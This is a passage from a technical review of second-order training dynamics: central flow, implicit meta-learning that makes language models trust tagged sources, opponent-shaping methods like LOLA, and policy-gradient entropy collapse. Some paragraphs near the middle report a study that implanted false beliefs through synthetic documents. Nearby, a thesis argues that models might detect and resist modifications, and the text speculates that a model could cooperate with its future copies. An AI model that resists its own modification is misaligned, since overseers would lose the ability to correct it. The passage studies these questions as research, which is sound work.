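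Cohen and colleagues derive a differential equation, the *central flow*, for the path averaged over the swings, rather than trying to predict each swing. The loss falls steadily along this path, and the real loss is higher by a contribution from the swings. The derivation is informal, but the central flow closely predicted long training runs on several kinds of network. The modified loss with the gradient-norm penalty was slightly more accurate than gradient flow before training reached the edge of stability, but failed after that. Most of the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow arises after training reaches the edge.

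For the adaptive optimiser RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average in the numerator, the small-step formula predicts a push away from flat regions. But using the central flow, Cohen and colleagues find that an oscillating RMSProp moves towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps. The two results apply to different regimes, so neither shows which effect dominates over a whole run.

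The central flow covers only full-batch training. Researchers have seen similar behaviour with minibatches, but Cohen and colleagues leave deriving one for SGD as an open problem. Existing descriptions of SGD's average path, including those for label noise, apply only in limiting cases such as very small α, and only once the loss is close to zero.

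## Language models that learn more from sources marked as reliable

Small gradients and flat solutions affect how strongly later training moves a network overall, but training can also make a network learn more from some later examples than from others, even when the loss function is the same for all of them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found this in language models and reported it in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, later retitled *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They call the effect implicit meta-learning because the models become better at learning from one kind of source, even though no part of the training differentiates through an update.

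### Two stages of fine-tuning

The main experiments use facts about 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each person, such as when they were born and what they did. The team replaced most of the names with random five-character strings, so a question might ask when "xyz" was born. A model can learn who xyz is from a definition, a separate training example containing a tag, the string and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags are also random strings, so they mean nothing to the model at first.

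In the first stage, one tag (the reliable tag) appears only on correct definitions, and the other (the unreliable tag) appears only on wrong ones, where the name doesn't match the answers to the questions about that string.

| Stage | People | Definition | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | Reliable tag, correct | Yes |
| First | 1,000 | Unreliable tag, wrong | Yes |
| First | 400 | None | Yes |
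| First | 400 | None, real names kept | Yes |
| Second | 400 | Reliable tag, correct | No |
| Second | 400 | Unreliable tag, correct | No |
| Neither | 400 | None | No |

The main model was the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an openly available language model. It trained for 20 passes over about 16,000 examples in the first stage and 10 passes over 800 definitions in the second, in batches of 256. This makes roughly 1,250 updates in the first stage and at most 40 in the second.

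All 800 of those definitions are correct, and they describe people who had not appeared earlier in the fine-tuning. After training on them, the model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The paper plots the accuracies without stating the size of the gap, but the gap is clear over 20 random seeds, each with new strings, tags and groups. It was wider when the team asked "What is the name of xyz?", a form of question that never occurred in the fine-tuning.

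### Controls and variations

The training losses on the two kinds of definition were practically identical within each stage, so the model did not simply memorise one kind better. The two kinds differed only in how much they changed the model's answers to questions.

The 400 people who appear in neither stage provide a baseline. Accuracy on them is well above zero because a model can often guess a person's gender or occupation. Wrong definitions in the first stage made accuracy slightly lower than it was for people with no definition, so the model did learn something from those definitions, even though they made the training questions harder to answer.

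Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how often the definitions under each tag were correct. When half the definitions under each tag were correct, the tag made no difference. As the tags became more informative, the difference in influence between the two tags' definitions grew. At 95% reliability, wrong definitions under the reliable tag influenced the model more than correct ones under the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the wrong ones.

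The effect also appeared when the model trained on both stages together, and with questions about books, films and other creative works. It appeared in larger versions of GPT-Neo and in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The effect was generally stronger in larger models, perhaps only because they store more information about the people in the questions. In T5, which has a different architecture, the two-stage effect appeared for famous people but not for creative works.

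The effect does not require pretraining. In one experiment, a small transformer trained from scratch learned that random strings stood for numbers between 0 and 99, and answered whether a string's number was in a list of eight. The effect appeared with 12 training questions per string. With more questions, accuracy on unseen questions rose to as much as 99%, but the definitions stopped making a difference and the effect vanished. This suggests that the model learns to distinguish the tags only while definitions still help it answer questions.

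The effect also occurred in a convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters that learned labels for grids of handwritten digits. The trainer generated new images at every step, so the effect does not depend on repeating examples. The effect required at least about 50 grid-label pairs and grew with their number.

### Alignment between definitions and questions

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that SGD's implicit preference for gradient alignment may cause the effect. The first stage of training would move the model to parameters where the gradient on a definition with the reliable tag points in a similar direction to the gradients on questions about the same string. A later update on such a definition would then also improve the model's answers to those questions.

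To check for this, they computed gradients during the first stage for the people reserved for the second, before the model had trained on any of those people's definitions. For each person, they compared the gradient of the definition with the gradient of each question, using all the model's parameters, and averaged the results. They compared the gradients by inner product, cosine and squared distance.

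Gradients were more aligned under the reliable tag by the first two measures, which confirms that the first stage had already changed how the model would respond to the new definitions. However, this finding is close to a restatement of the effect. The inner product measures how much a small step on a definition helps with a question, so it should be larger under the reliable tag if the model learns more from those definitions, whatever the cause.

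The squared distance is more informative about the cause, because the variance penalty that Smith and colleagues derived for shuffled SGD is proportional to the average squared distance over all pairs of gradients. If that penalty had aligned the gradients, one might expect smaller distances under the reliable tag, but they were similar or larger. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to longer gradients under the reliable tag, which increase the distance even when the directions agree. That explains the distances, but the link to the variance penalty still lacks support from the measure closest to it.

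The result doesn't rule out the link either. The penalty concerns all pairs of training gradients, but the team could compare each definition's gradient only with those of its own questions. Gradients of billion-parameter models take too much memory to store many at once. For the people in the first stage, all three measures did show more alignment under the reliable tag.

### Changing the batch size

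The variance penalty weakens as batches get larger, so the hypothesis predicts that the effect will weaken too. The team tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on both stages together until it converged. The effect shrank as the batch size rose and nearly disappeared when one batch held all the data.

This agrees with the direction of the prediction, but it is a weak test of the α/B scaling. At a fixed learning rate, the penalty should be about eight times as strong with batches of 32 examples as with batches of 256, yet the trend showed signs of reversing at 32. A more direct test would compare runs with different α and B but the same α/B. The paper doesn't include this comparison or fit a curve to the results.

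Larger batches also lowered the models' overall performance. A model that learns less from all its data may well learn less about the tags, even if the implicit penalty stays the same. Novack and colleagues added the penalty explicitly to large-batch training of image classifiers. Doing the same with these language models could show whether the penalty restores the difference between the tags, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues report no such experiment.

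The optimiser is a further complication, because the language models were trained with Adafactor, an adaptive optimiser like Adam, rather than plain SGD. The image network used AdamW, a variant of Adam. The effect therefore occurs with two optimisers, but the tasks and networks also differed, and the paper has no comparison that changes only the optimiser.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the lack of a conclusive explanation. They see the batch-size results as some evidence that SGD's implicit regularization plays a part.

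### Selective retrieval

In the paper's second explanation, the model stores the definitions in its parameters during the first stage, in slightly different ways depending on the tag. It then learns to draw on those with the reliable tag when answering questions, because they help. In the second stage, it stores new definitions similarly to old ones with the same tag, so it draws more on those with the reliable tag. The paper treats this explanation as compatible with gradient alignment, since gradient alignment concerns why training has this result and the second explanation concerns how the parameters represent it.

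A small model, which the paper doesn't use, shows how closely the two can be connected. Let w be how well the network has learned a definition, and t how much its answers draw on definitions with the same tag. The definition has loss ½(w − 1)². The network's answer to a question is tw, and the right answer is +1 if the definition is correct and −1 if it is wrong, so the question has loss ½(tw − 1)² or ½(tw + 1)², respectively. Both tags start at w = 0 and t = 0.5, with α = 0.1.

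A step on the definition raises w to 0.1. A step on the question then raises t to 0.5095 if the definition is correct and lowers it to 0.4895 if it is wrong. In the frozen-gradient comparison, t would not move, because at w = 0 the answer is zero whatever t is. Nearly all of the change comes from the second-order term, α²H₂g₁, which contributes +0.01 or −0.01 to t. At w = 0, the inner product of the two gradients is t for a correct definition and −t for a wrong one, so learning which definitions to use appears in the expansion as a preference for aligned gradients.

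Suppose t has risen for one tag and fallen for the other, and the network then takes a step on a new definition. With either tag, w rises to 0.1 and the loss on the definition falls by the same amount, but the answer to a question changes by 0.1t, which differs between the tags. This reproduces the main finding, including the identical training losses.

But this mechanism does not depend on small batches. Two full-batch steps on the sum of the definition and question losses bring t to 0.514 for a correct definition and 0.495 for a wrong one. Once w is no longer zero, the ordinary gradient of the question loss changes t at every step. The small model therefore predicts that the effect survives full-batch training, but in the Pythia experiment it practically disappeared. Either the general drop in performance hid it, or small batches do something in real networks that the small model leaves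 out.

There is also evidence against selective retrieval in its original form. If the network suppressed unreliable definitions when answering, it would need some internal record of which ones were unreliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for that record with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activations. The probe did not find it for definitions in the usual order, with the tag first, even though the effect was present. In a 2024 summary, Krasheninnikov concludes that the hypothesis is "wrong / incomplete as stated".

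The tag might instead act when the network learns a definition. Because the tag comes before the name, it can alter the activations from which the network predicts the name, and so alter which parameters the update changes. Results on word order fit this idea. When the tag came last, a model that reads left to right could not use it to predict the name, and the effect disappeared for questions about who a string referred to and weakened for the ordinary questions. But word order also matters for other reasons. The models failed to connect a string with a person when the name came before the string, a known weakness of language models, which can learn a fact in one direction without learning the reverse.

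A simpler reading is that the model learned to treat the tags as something like "is" and "isn't". It would then be right not to identify qwe with Marie Curie after reading that qwe isn't Curie. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept this as an interpretation but don't think it explains the result, because the second stage rewards the model only for predicting the text of the definitions and contains no questions that would reward using their meaning elsewhere.

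### Later work

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether markers of credibility matter in more natural text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents and as many ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents were built around a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. Some versions attributed the claim to well-known people and institutions, others to invented ones, and others to no recognisable source.

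These changes did not strongly affect how far the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with lay language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Slocum and colleagues conclude that consistency between documents and clear repetition of the claim matter more than apparent credibility.

Their experiment is not a replication, because it has no first stage in which one kind of source proves more useful than another. The model could have learned such a difference only in pretraining. And when thousands of documents support the same claim, the model may adopt it so readily that the source makes little difference. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about extending the findings on artificial tags to real signs of reliability.

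*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov et al.), a follow-up with the same first author, examined whether models keep track of when they learned something. The team fine-tuned a model on several separate sets of facts in a known order. The average activations for the sets lay along a line in the order of training. Probes distinguished early from late facts with about 90% accuracy, including facts about people the probes had not been trained on. After further fine-tuning, the model itself could report the training stage for people left out of that fine-tuning with about 80% accuracy.

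*Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, presents both results and argues that the record of training order could help models detect and resist modifications. The probes show that this information is present in the model, but they don't show that it changes how the model learns.

### Learning from data that the model did not choose

The tag experiments show that training can change how strongly particular kinds of later data update a model, which is one thing the second claim requires. The effect is measurable in language models with billions of parameters and carries over to statements about new people.

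The first stage, however, did not reward the model for anything that happened in the second. Relying on the reliable tag lowered the loss on first-stage questions, and the habit then carried over. If the researchers had swapped the meanings of the tags for the second stage, the first-stage updates would have been the same. The model's outputs also did not affect which definitions or tags came next. A model that wrote some of its own training text could make that text more effective by adding the reliable tag, but these experiments did not reward doing so.

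Krasheninnikov and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model that learns more from reliable-looking text might adopt principles of reasoning described there. One example is functional decision theory, which encourages an agent to cooperate with others that reason in a similar way. A model trained only to predict the next token might then cooperate with future copies of itself, for example by accepting a worse result on the present example to make later ones more predictable. Their paper reports no experiment on this. It would be a different route to non-myopic behaviour, because the model would learn the aim from its data, while the training updates would still penalise the worse result on the present example.

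## Two learners updated at the same time

For a single learner, the curvature term H₂g₁ and the shaping term H₁g₂ act on the same parameters, and with exchangeable batches they have the same average. They are easier to tell apart with two learners, each with its own parameters and loss. Each learner's step changes the other's next gradient, but the learner's own updates don't necessarily reward it for that change.

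### The correction for simultaneous descent

Let player 1 have parameters φ and loss E₁, and player 2 parameters θ and loss E₂. Both losses can depend on both sets of parameters. In simultaneous gradient descent, the players compute their gradients at the current point and then step together:

φ ← φ − α∇φE₁

θ ← θ − α∇θE₂

Here ∇φE₁ is the gradient of E₁ with respect to φ alone. Let ∇φφE₁ and ∇φθE₁ be the matrices that describe how this gradient changes with φ and with θ. By the time player 1 takes its second step, both φ and θ have moved, so its gradient is

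∇φE₁ − α(∇φφE₁∇φE₁ + ∇φθE₁∇θE₂) + O(α²)

After two steps, player 1 is therefore at

φ₀ − 2α∇φE₁ + α²(∇φφE₁∇φE₁ + ∇φθE₁∇θE₂) + O(α³)

The product ∇φφE₁∇φE₁ is the familiar Hessian times gradient, restricted to player 1's own parameters. The product ∇φθE₁∇θE₂ is the change in player 1's gradient caused by player 2's step. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, call them the self term and the interaction term. Using backward error analysis, they find that simultaneous descent follows a flow in which player 1's velocity has the extra part

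−(α/2)(∇φφE₁∇φE₁ + ∇φθE₁∇θE₂)

As with full-batch descent, the correction is negative relative to gradient flow and positive relative to frozen gradients.

A small gift game shows that the interaction term can leave out player 1's benefit from influencing player 2's updates. Player 1 gives an amount x and receives an amount y. Its loss is E₁ = ½x² − 2y, where ½x² is the loss from giving and 2y is the benefit from receiving. Player 2 imitates player 1, with loss E₂ = ½(y − x)². Player 1's gradient is x, which doesn't depend on y, so the interaction term is zero. At every step x is multiplied by 1 − α, and both gifts shrink to zero. Player 2 would eventually have matched any constant gift, so holding x at 2 would have left player 1 with a loss of −2 instead of 0.

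Player 1 would follow the same path if each unit it received were worth 1,000. In any game, adding a function of only player 2's parameters, θ, to player 1's loss, E₁, leaves ∇φE₁ unchanged, so both players take the same steps for any α. But it can change ∇θE₁ by any amount. This rules out credit based on ∇θE₁ at every order in α, not just the second.

### Differentiating through the other player's step

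Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, deliberately added this credit. In their method, LOLA, player 1 minimises the loss it would have after player 2's next step:

E₁(φ, θ − α∇θE₂)

Player 2's step depends on φ, because ∇θE₂ does. Differentiating through the step gives

∇φE₁ − α∇φθE₁∇θE₂ − α∇φθE₂∇θE₁ + O(α²)

The middle term is again the interaction term, which lets player 1 react to the step player 2 is about to take. The last term is the shaping term. The matrix ∇φθE₂ describes how player 2's gradient depends on φ, so its product with ∇θE₁ gives φ credit for changing player 2's step in a way that lowers E₁.

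In the gift game, player 1's gradient becomes x − 2α. With α = 0.1, x settles at 0.2, player 2 matches the gift, and player 1's loss is −0.38. This is better, but still far from −2, because LOLA counts only the effect on the next step. *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) calls earlier methods for influencing other learners myopic because they account for only a limited number of future updates. Its method instead maximises average reward once all the policies have settled.

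### Behaviour with and without the shaping term

The standard test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players either cooperate or defect. They score −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 0 and the other scores −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The two equilibria of interest are always defecting and tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

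Over 50 runs with exact gradients, ordinary learners averaged −1.98 per round and LOLA learners −1.06. Foerster and colleagues put the rate of tit-for-tat at 20.8% for ordinary learners and 81.0% for LOLA. The 20.8% can't mean that a fifth of the ordinary pairs cooperated throughout, since their average would then have been about −1.8. When the players estimated gradients from sampled games, the averages were −1.98 for ordinary learners and −1.17 for LOLA.

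Ordinary and LOLA learners both got credit for later rounds of the same game, but LOLA learners also got credit for their effect on the other player's next update. When a LOLA learner was paired with an ordinary one, it scored −1.28 and its partner scored −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners did when paired together.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) best isolate the shaping term in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, where they tested LookAhead, a rule that keeps the interaction term but drops the shaping term. LookAhead learners mostly defected, as ordinary learners did, while LOLA learners mostly played tit-for-tat. The original LOLA experiments kept the shaping term and dropped the interaction term, and the players cooperated. Cooperation in this game therefore depends on the shaping term. But the game is tiny and Letcher and colleagues used α = 1, so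 the results are weak evidence of how strong a small second-order correction would be in a large network.

Shaping can also make both players worse off. In a game from Letcher and colleagues, two riders face opposite ways on a tandem and each wants to pedal forwards. Their losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Ordinary descent stops where x + y = 1, with an average loss of 0. Two LOLA learners with α = 0.1 end up at x + y = 4/3, with an average loss of 4/9. Each pushes harder because it models the other as an ordinary learner that will give way.

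The tandem game also shows that the shaping term differs from the self and interaction terms at points where both players' gradients are zero. The self and interaction terms are zero there, so simultaneous descent leaves the parameters unchanged. The shaping term can be nonzero, because ∇θE₁ can be. It can therefore hold a player at a behaviour that the player's own gradient would otherwise remove, as it does with the gift of 0.2.

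More recent methods don't need second derivatives or access to the other player's parameters. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) train an agent on sequences of episodes, and the other players update their policies between episodes. The agent's objective is its total reward over the sequence. An ordinary policy gradient on this objective credits an action for rewards in later episodes, including those it caused by changing what another player learned.

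The other players learn from batches of B parallel episodes, so a single action changes their update by only about 1/B, but the update affects all B of the episodes that follow. The method therefore averages later rewards over the whole batch and sums the contributions of the parallel episodes instead of averaging them. Otherwise the shaping signal would vanish as B grew.

Meulemans and colleagues report cooperation and high returns on standard social dilemmas, including one in which the players must coordinate over many actions.

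### When the correction has a modified loss

Simultaneous descent could be optimising something beyond the players' losses even without a shaping term. For player 1, this would require a function whose gradient with respect to φ is the interaction term. Rosca and colleagues find such functions for two kinds of game.

In a common-payoff game, both players have the same loss E, and the interaction term is the gradient of ½‖∇θE‖². The players are then two parts of one network. If they update simultaneously with equal learning rates, both have the modified loss from full-batch descent, E + (α/4)‖∇E‖². If they take turns with equal learning rates, the second player's modified loss is lower when the first player's gradient is larger. When Rosca and colleagues split an MNIST network into two halves and trained them in turn, gradient norms were indeed higher, and training was unstable.

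In a zero-sum game, E₂ = −E₁ and the interaction term changes sign, so each player's modified loss penalises a large gradient for that player and favours a larger one for its opponent. For example, with E₁ = xy and E₂ = −xy, gradient flow circles the equilibrium at (0, 0) at a constant distance, but each simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + α². With α = 0.1, the players are 64% further away after 100 steps.

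This drift can make a stable equilibrium unstable. Adding 0.02x² to E₁ and 0.02y² to E₂ makes gradient flow spiral toward (0, 0), but simultaneous descent with α = 0.1 still spirals away from it. The modified loss of a single learner can't have this effect, because every local minimum of the original loss is also a local minimum of the modified loss.

In other games, the interaction term need not be the gradient of any function. Suppose player 1 controls a and b, player 2 controls c and d, and the losses are

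E₁ = ac + bd and E₂ = ad − bc

Player 2's gradient and player 1's interaction term are both (−b, a). Drawn as arrows in the plane of a and b, the interaction term circulates around the origin. It can't be the gradient of any function, because that function would have to rise all the way around a circle and yet return to its starting value.

A correction like this cannot be read as an objective that player 1 is implicitly maximising, because it does not rank player 1's policies. It pushes player 1 from one policy to a second, then to a third, and eventually back to the first. One can still work out where it pushes from a given point and whether it makes training unstable.

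Rosca and Deisenroth construct a modified loss for any two-player game by holding player 2's previous gradient fixed. Player 1's loss then gains the term (α/2) ∇θE₁ · (player 2's previous gradient). Like their modified loss for successive SGD batches, this one is valid only locally and does not reward changing the fixed gradient.

### Tests on image generators

Rosca and colleagues tested the zero-sum analysis on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. They trained networks with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, using SGD without momentum, and scored the images with an automatic measure of quality and variety.

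Simultaneous descent did substantially worse than updating the discriminator and generator in turn, and worse than fourth-order Runge–Kutta, which follows gradient flow much more closely. With explicit penalties that cancelled only the interaction terms, simultaneous descent performed as well as Runge–Kutta and matched Adam's best score, though it took more iterations than Adam and varied more between random seeds.

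The penalties had the strength the theory predicts, without tuning, so this is good evidence that interaction terms matter in real networks. However, the published curves show the best 10% of models from a sweep over learning rates and seeds, and cancelling the terms did not help at every learning rate. With another common generator loss, which makes the game non-zero-sum, it made little difference whether the networks were updated together or in turn.

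### One learner and its later self

A policy and its later self can be treated as two players. The earlier policy's goal is a low loss L₂ in the next episode, and a step on L₁ produces the later policy. The product H₂g₁ then corresponds to the interaction term and H₁g₂ to the shaping term. The games show that a learner can strongly influence another learner's updates, and its own loss can depend heavily on them, even when training doesn't reward that influence. The other learner's steps change the first learner's gradient, but that gradient doesn't credit the first learner for causing those steps.

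The exact argument from the gift game doesn't carry over to a single learner, because the two players have separate parameters. In simultaneous descent, neither player computes ∇θE₁, so adding a function of θ to E₁ doesn't change their updates. A single learner computes g₂ at its second step and applies it to the same parameters it updated at its first.

In common-payoff and zero-sum games, E₂ = ±E₁, so the two terms, ∇φθE₁∇θE₂ and ∇φθE₂∇θE₁, are the same vector. Compared with following frozen gradients, simultaneous descent then moves a player partly as if that player were shaping the other. Exchangeable batches have a similar effect for a single learner, but only on average. Under myopic training, today's reward and tomorrow's are different functions, like the two losses in the gift game, so there is no general reason for the terms to match.

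E₁ and E₂ are fixed functions that average over the players' actions. A policy training on its own episodes instead computes each update from the actions it sampled, and those actions can also determine what the next episode contains. The two-player expansion omits this link between successive updates.

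## Policy gradients on freshly collected episodes

A policy trained by reinforcement learning generates its own training data. The more often it takes an action, the more of its updates come from that action. The derivations for shuffled data and for two players did not include this effect. Suppose only the parameters carry over between episodes. An action can then affect reward in later episodes only through the update it produces.

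### The average of several updates

Let J(θ) be the expected reward of an episode, and let ∇J and H be its gradient and Hessian. A REINFORCE update is α times a noisy estimate ĝ whose average at the current parameters is ∇J. The first step moves the parameters by αĝ₁. The second episode comes from the updated policy, so its average gradient is ∇J at the new point, or about ∇J + αHĝ₁. Averaging over the first episode as well, two steps end at

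θ₀ + 2α∇J + α²H∇J + O(α³)

This is the full-batch formula with the signs changed for climbing instead of descending. By the same calculation as before, the average after k steps differs from gradient flow by −½kα²H∇J, which is what one would get by following the flow uphill on

J − (α/4)‖∇J‖²

Barrett and Dherin derived this penalty for a fixed dataset. It also applies when the policy's actions determine its data, because ∇J already includes the parameters' effect on those actions. Fresh episodes add no variance penalty because, like batches drawn with replacement, they don't have to together make up a fixed dataset.

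For ordinary SGD, *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) proves that the same penalty appears alongside a separate random term. Over a few steps, the random term's effect on the average path is of order α³. Over about 1/α steps, however, the noise accumulates and, through the third derivatives of J, can shift the average path by as much as the penalty does.

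The penalty favours policies that receive small expected updates, which include nearly deterministic policies under the usual policy parameterisations. To first order, α‖∇J‖² is also the expected gain in reward from the next update. Relative to gradient flow, the term therefore slightly penalises policies that are about to improve, and it does not reward policies for steering an update towards later reward.

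The sign flips in the frozen-gradient comparison, and real steps do move towards policies that are about to improve. All episodes share one J here, so the curvature term and the shaping term have the same average, as they do in Reptile. But this effect could at most favour faster learning of the reward that each episode already gives. As with full-batch descent at a small enough α, it can't preserve a behaviour that the gradient of J would remove.

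### A two-armed bandit

In a two-armed bandit, each episode consists of choosing one of two options, or arms. Here the good arm gives a reward of 1 and the bad arm gives 0, and the policy chooses the good arm with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so J = p. This has the same form as the daily gift example, with choosing the good arm in place of taking the point, so the gradient is p(1 − p) and the second derivative is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

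At p = 0.2 the gradient is 0.16 and the second derivative is 0.096. With the sampled actions held fixed, the curvature of the log-probabilities contributes −0.032 to the second derivative. The other +0.128 arises because a higher θ makes the policy choose the good arm more often. An expansion that treated the episodes as given data would omit this positive term and get the sign of the second derivative wrong.

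With α = 0.1, the penalty reduces the gradient of 0.16 by (α/2) × 0.096 × 0.16, or about 0.0008. This reduction is 0.48% of the gradient, close to the maximum for any p. The percentage is proportional to the reward gap, so a gap of 10 would make it 4.8%.

An effect this small would be hard to detect experimentally. At p = 0.2, a single REINFORCE gradient has a standard deviation of 0.32, about 400 times the correction. Reducing the noise to the size of the correction would require averaging about 170,000 episodes from the same policy.

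### Lucky samples and baselines

Sampling has a much larger effect that is easy to confuse with the penalty. Suppose that both arms give a reward of 1. Then J is constant, so the penalty is zero. But REINFORCE still makes whichever arm the policy chose more likely, because that arm gave a reward. If p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, choosing the first arm once raises its probability to 0.5125.

This effect is first order in α. It averages to zero over all the choices the policy could make, but it need not be zero in a single run, which samples only some of them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares it to genetic drift, in which a gene can spread through a small population by chance. When each update averages over a group of G samples, the fluctuations are proportional to the learning rate and shrink as 1/√G.

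Trainers usually subtract a number b, the baseline, from the reward before each update. This leaves the average update unchanged, because the gradient of log π averages to zero over the policy's own actions. The modified objective is therefore the same for every baseline, though individual runs differ. For the arms with rewards 1 and 0, with p = 0.5, α = 0.1 and b = −1, choosing the good arm moves θ by +0.1 and choosing the bad arm moves it by −0.05. With b = ½, both choices move it by +0.025. The average is +0.025 in both cases, but a bad choice makes the next bad choice more likely only with b = −1.

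A low baseline makthe policy more likely to repeat the action it has just taken, whatever that was, and a high one makes it less likely to. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls the tendency to repeat *committal* behaviour. To separate this effect from that of noise, the paper compares two baselines with the same variance, one above the minimum-variance baseline and the other an equal distance below it. The test was a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy chose the worst arm about 88% of the time. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best arm, while every run with the higher baseline reached the best.

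Chung and colleagues used natural policy gradient, which rescales updates according to how much they change the policy. In the two-armed bandit, it subtracts the baseline b from the reward, multiplies by the step size α and divides by the probability of the chosen arm. It adds the result to the policy parameter θ if the chosen arm was the better one and subtracts it otherwise. With b = −1, between 5% and 22% of runs ended on the worse arm, and the rate was higher with larger steps. Chung and colleagues also prove that a run can keep choosing the worse arm forever.

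Plain REINFORCE does not get permanently stuck in this way. If the policy keeps choosing the bad arm with b = −1, its chance of trying the good arm after t choices falls roughly as 1/(αt). The sum of these chances is infinite, so the policy will eventually try the good arm again. Under natural policy gradient, the chance falls exponentially, so the sum is finite and the policy may never try the good arm again. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) analyses baselines using the *committal rate*, a formal measure of this behaviour from earlier work. It finds that using the policy's expected reward as the baseline can ensure that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy.

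Chung and colleagues trace a policy's commitment to a cycle in which bad updates produce worse data, which then lead to more bad updates. A committed policy can look as though training had rewarded it for preserving its own behavior, but sampling every action often enough breaks the cycle without any change to the reward.

### Entropy collapse in language models

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and is zero for a policy that always does the same thing. The entropy of language models often drops to a very low level during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, which is known as entropy collapse. Recent studies have mostly found first-order causes for this, though the penalty in the modified objective could also contribute, since the objective favours nearly deterministic policies.

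Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each response's *advantage*, the difference between its score and the group's average. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives how one GRPO step changes entropy. When the policy samples its own responses, the factor that sets a token's effect on entropy averages to zero. Entropy therefore drifts steadily only if this factor is correlated with the advantages, as when a model keeps earning reward for "safe" responses that already had high probability.

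In experiments, too, the drift can go either way. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and traced the collapse in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. GRPO normally stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has risen by 20% from its value at sampling. Raising this limit to 28% made entropy rise instead of fall. In another run, they used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on a competition test was higher than without the bonus, so gaining reward evidently did not require the policy to become nearly deterministic.

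Software details also affect entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists numerical precision as one factor. The program that generates responses can also assign slightly different probabilities from the one that computes updates, and baselines then change the average update. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) finds that, under this mismatch, adding a constant to all advantages moves entropy in a direction that depends on whether the generating program's distribution is more or less concentrated than the policy's.

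Nearly deterministic policies do receive small updates in practice. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight independent responses contain no success at all. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the group contributes nothing to the reward gradient. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes models that produce near-identical responses after too much supervised fine-tuning and then barely learn from GRPO. By its measure of token entropy, the gap between a model with 1 epoch of fine-tuning and one with 5.8 epochs grew from 4.3-fold at step 10 to 12.3-fold at step 400. Such a policy persists because it receives little gradient, which can happen without training rewarding it for being hard to change.

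### Several steps on one batch of episodes

Collecting episodes takes a lot of time and compute, so trainers often take several gradient steps on each batch. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from which GRPO is derived, splits the batch into minibatches and may pass through them more than once. It weights each action by how much its probability has changed since sampling, and clips the weight to limit how far the policy moves. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) defines PPO's outer gradient as the parameters at the end of this inner loop minus the parameters at the start. Reptile's outer update has the same form, but its inner loop trains on a task instead of a batch of episodes.

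The resemblance allows an inference about what repeated steps favour, though it is not an established result about PPO. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the reweighted reward on minibatch i. During the inner loop the episodes are fixed, and in random order the minibatches are exchangeable. Compared with frozen gradients, each pair of steps on different minibatches then contributes, on average over orders,

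(α²/2) ∇(gᵢ·gⱼ)

which raises the inner product of the two gradients. This assumes small steps of plain SGD and no clipping.

If we also average over the episodes, little of interest remains. When the same policy collects all the episodes independently, two different minibatches share only their mean gradient, like batches from pooled data. With one action per episode, a single pass over the batch has the same average second-order term as fresh episodes would. A second pass pairs each minibatch with itself, and these pairs push towards *larger* variance between minibatches. A preference like Reptile's for additional agreement within a batch would require its episodes to share something that other batches don't, such as a subject.

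Longer episodes introduce a bias of the same order as the alignment term. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt et al., 2026) describes PPO as one correct policy-gradient step followed by increasingly biased steps, which rely on advantages and states from the old policy. The bias is at most proportional to the distance moved since sampling. That distance is of order α, and multiplying by the learning rate gives an error of order α² in the parameters. An experiment on alignment would have to distinguish this error from the alignment term.

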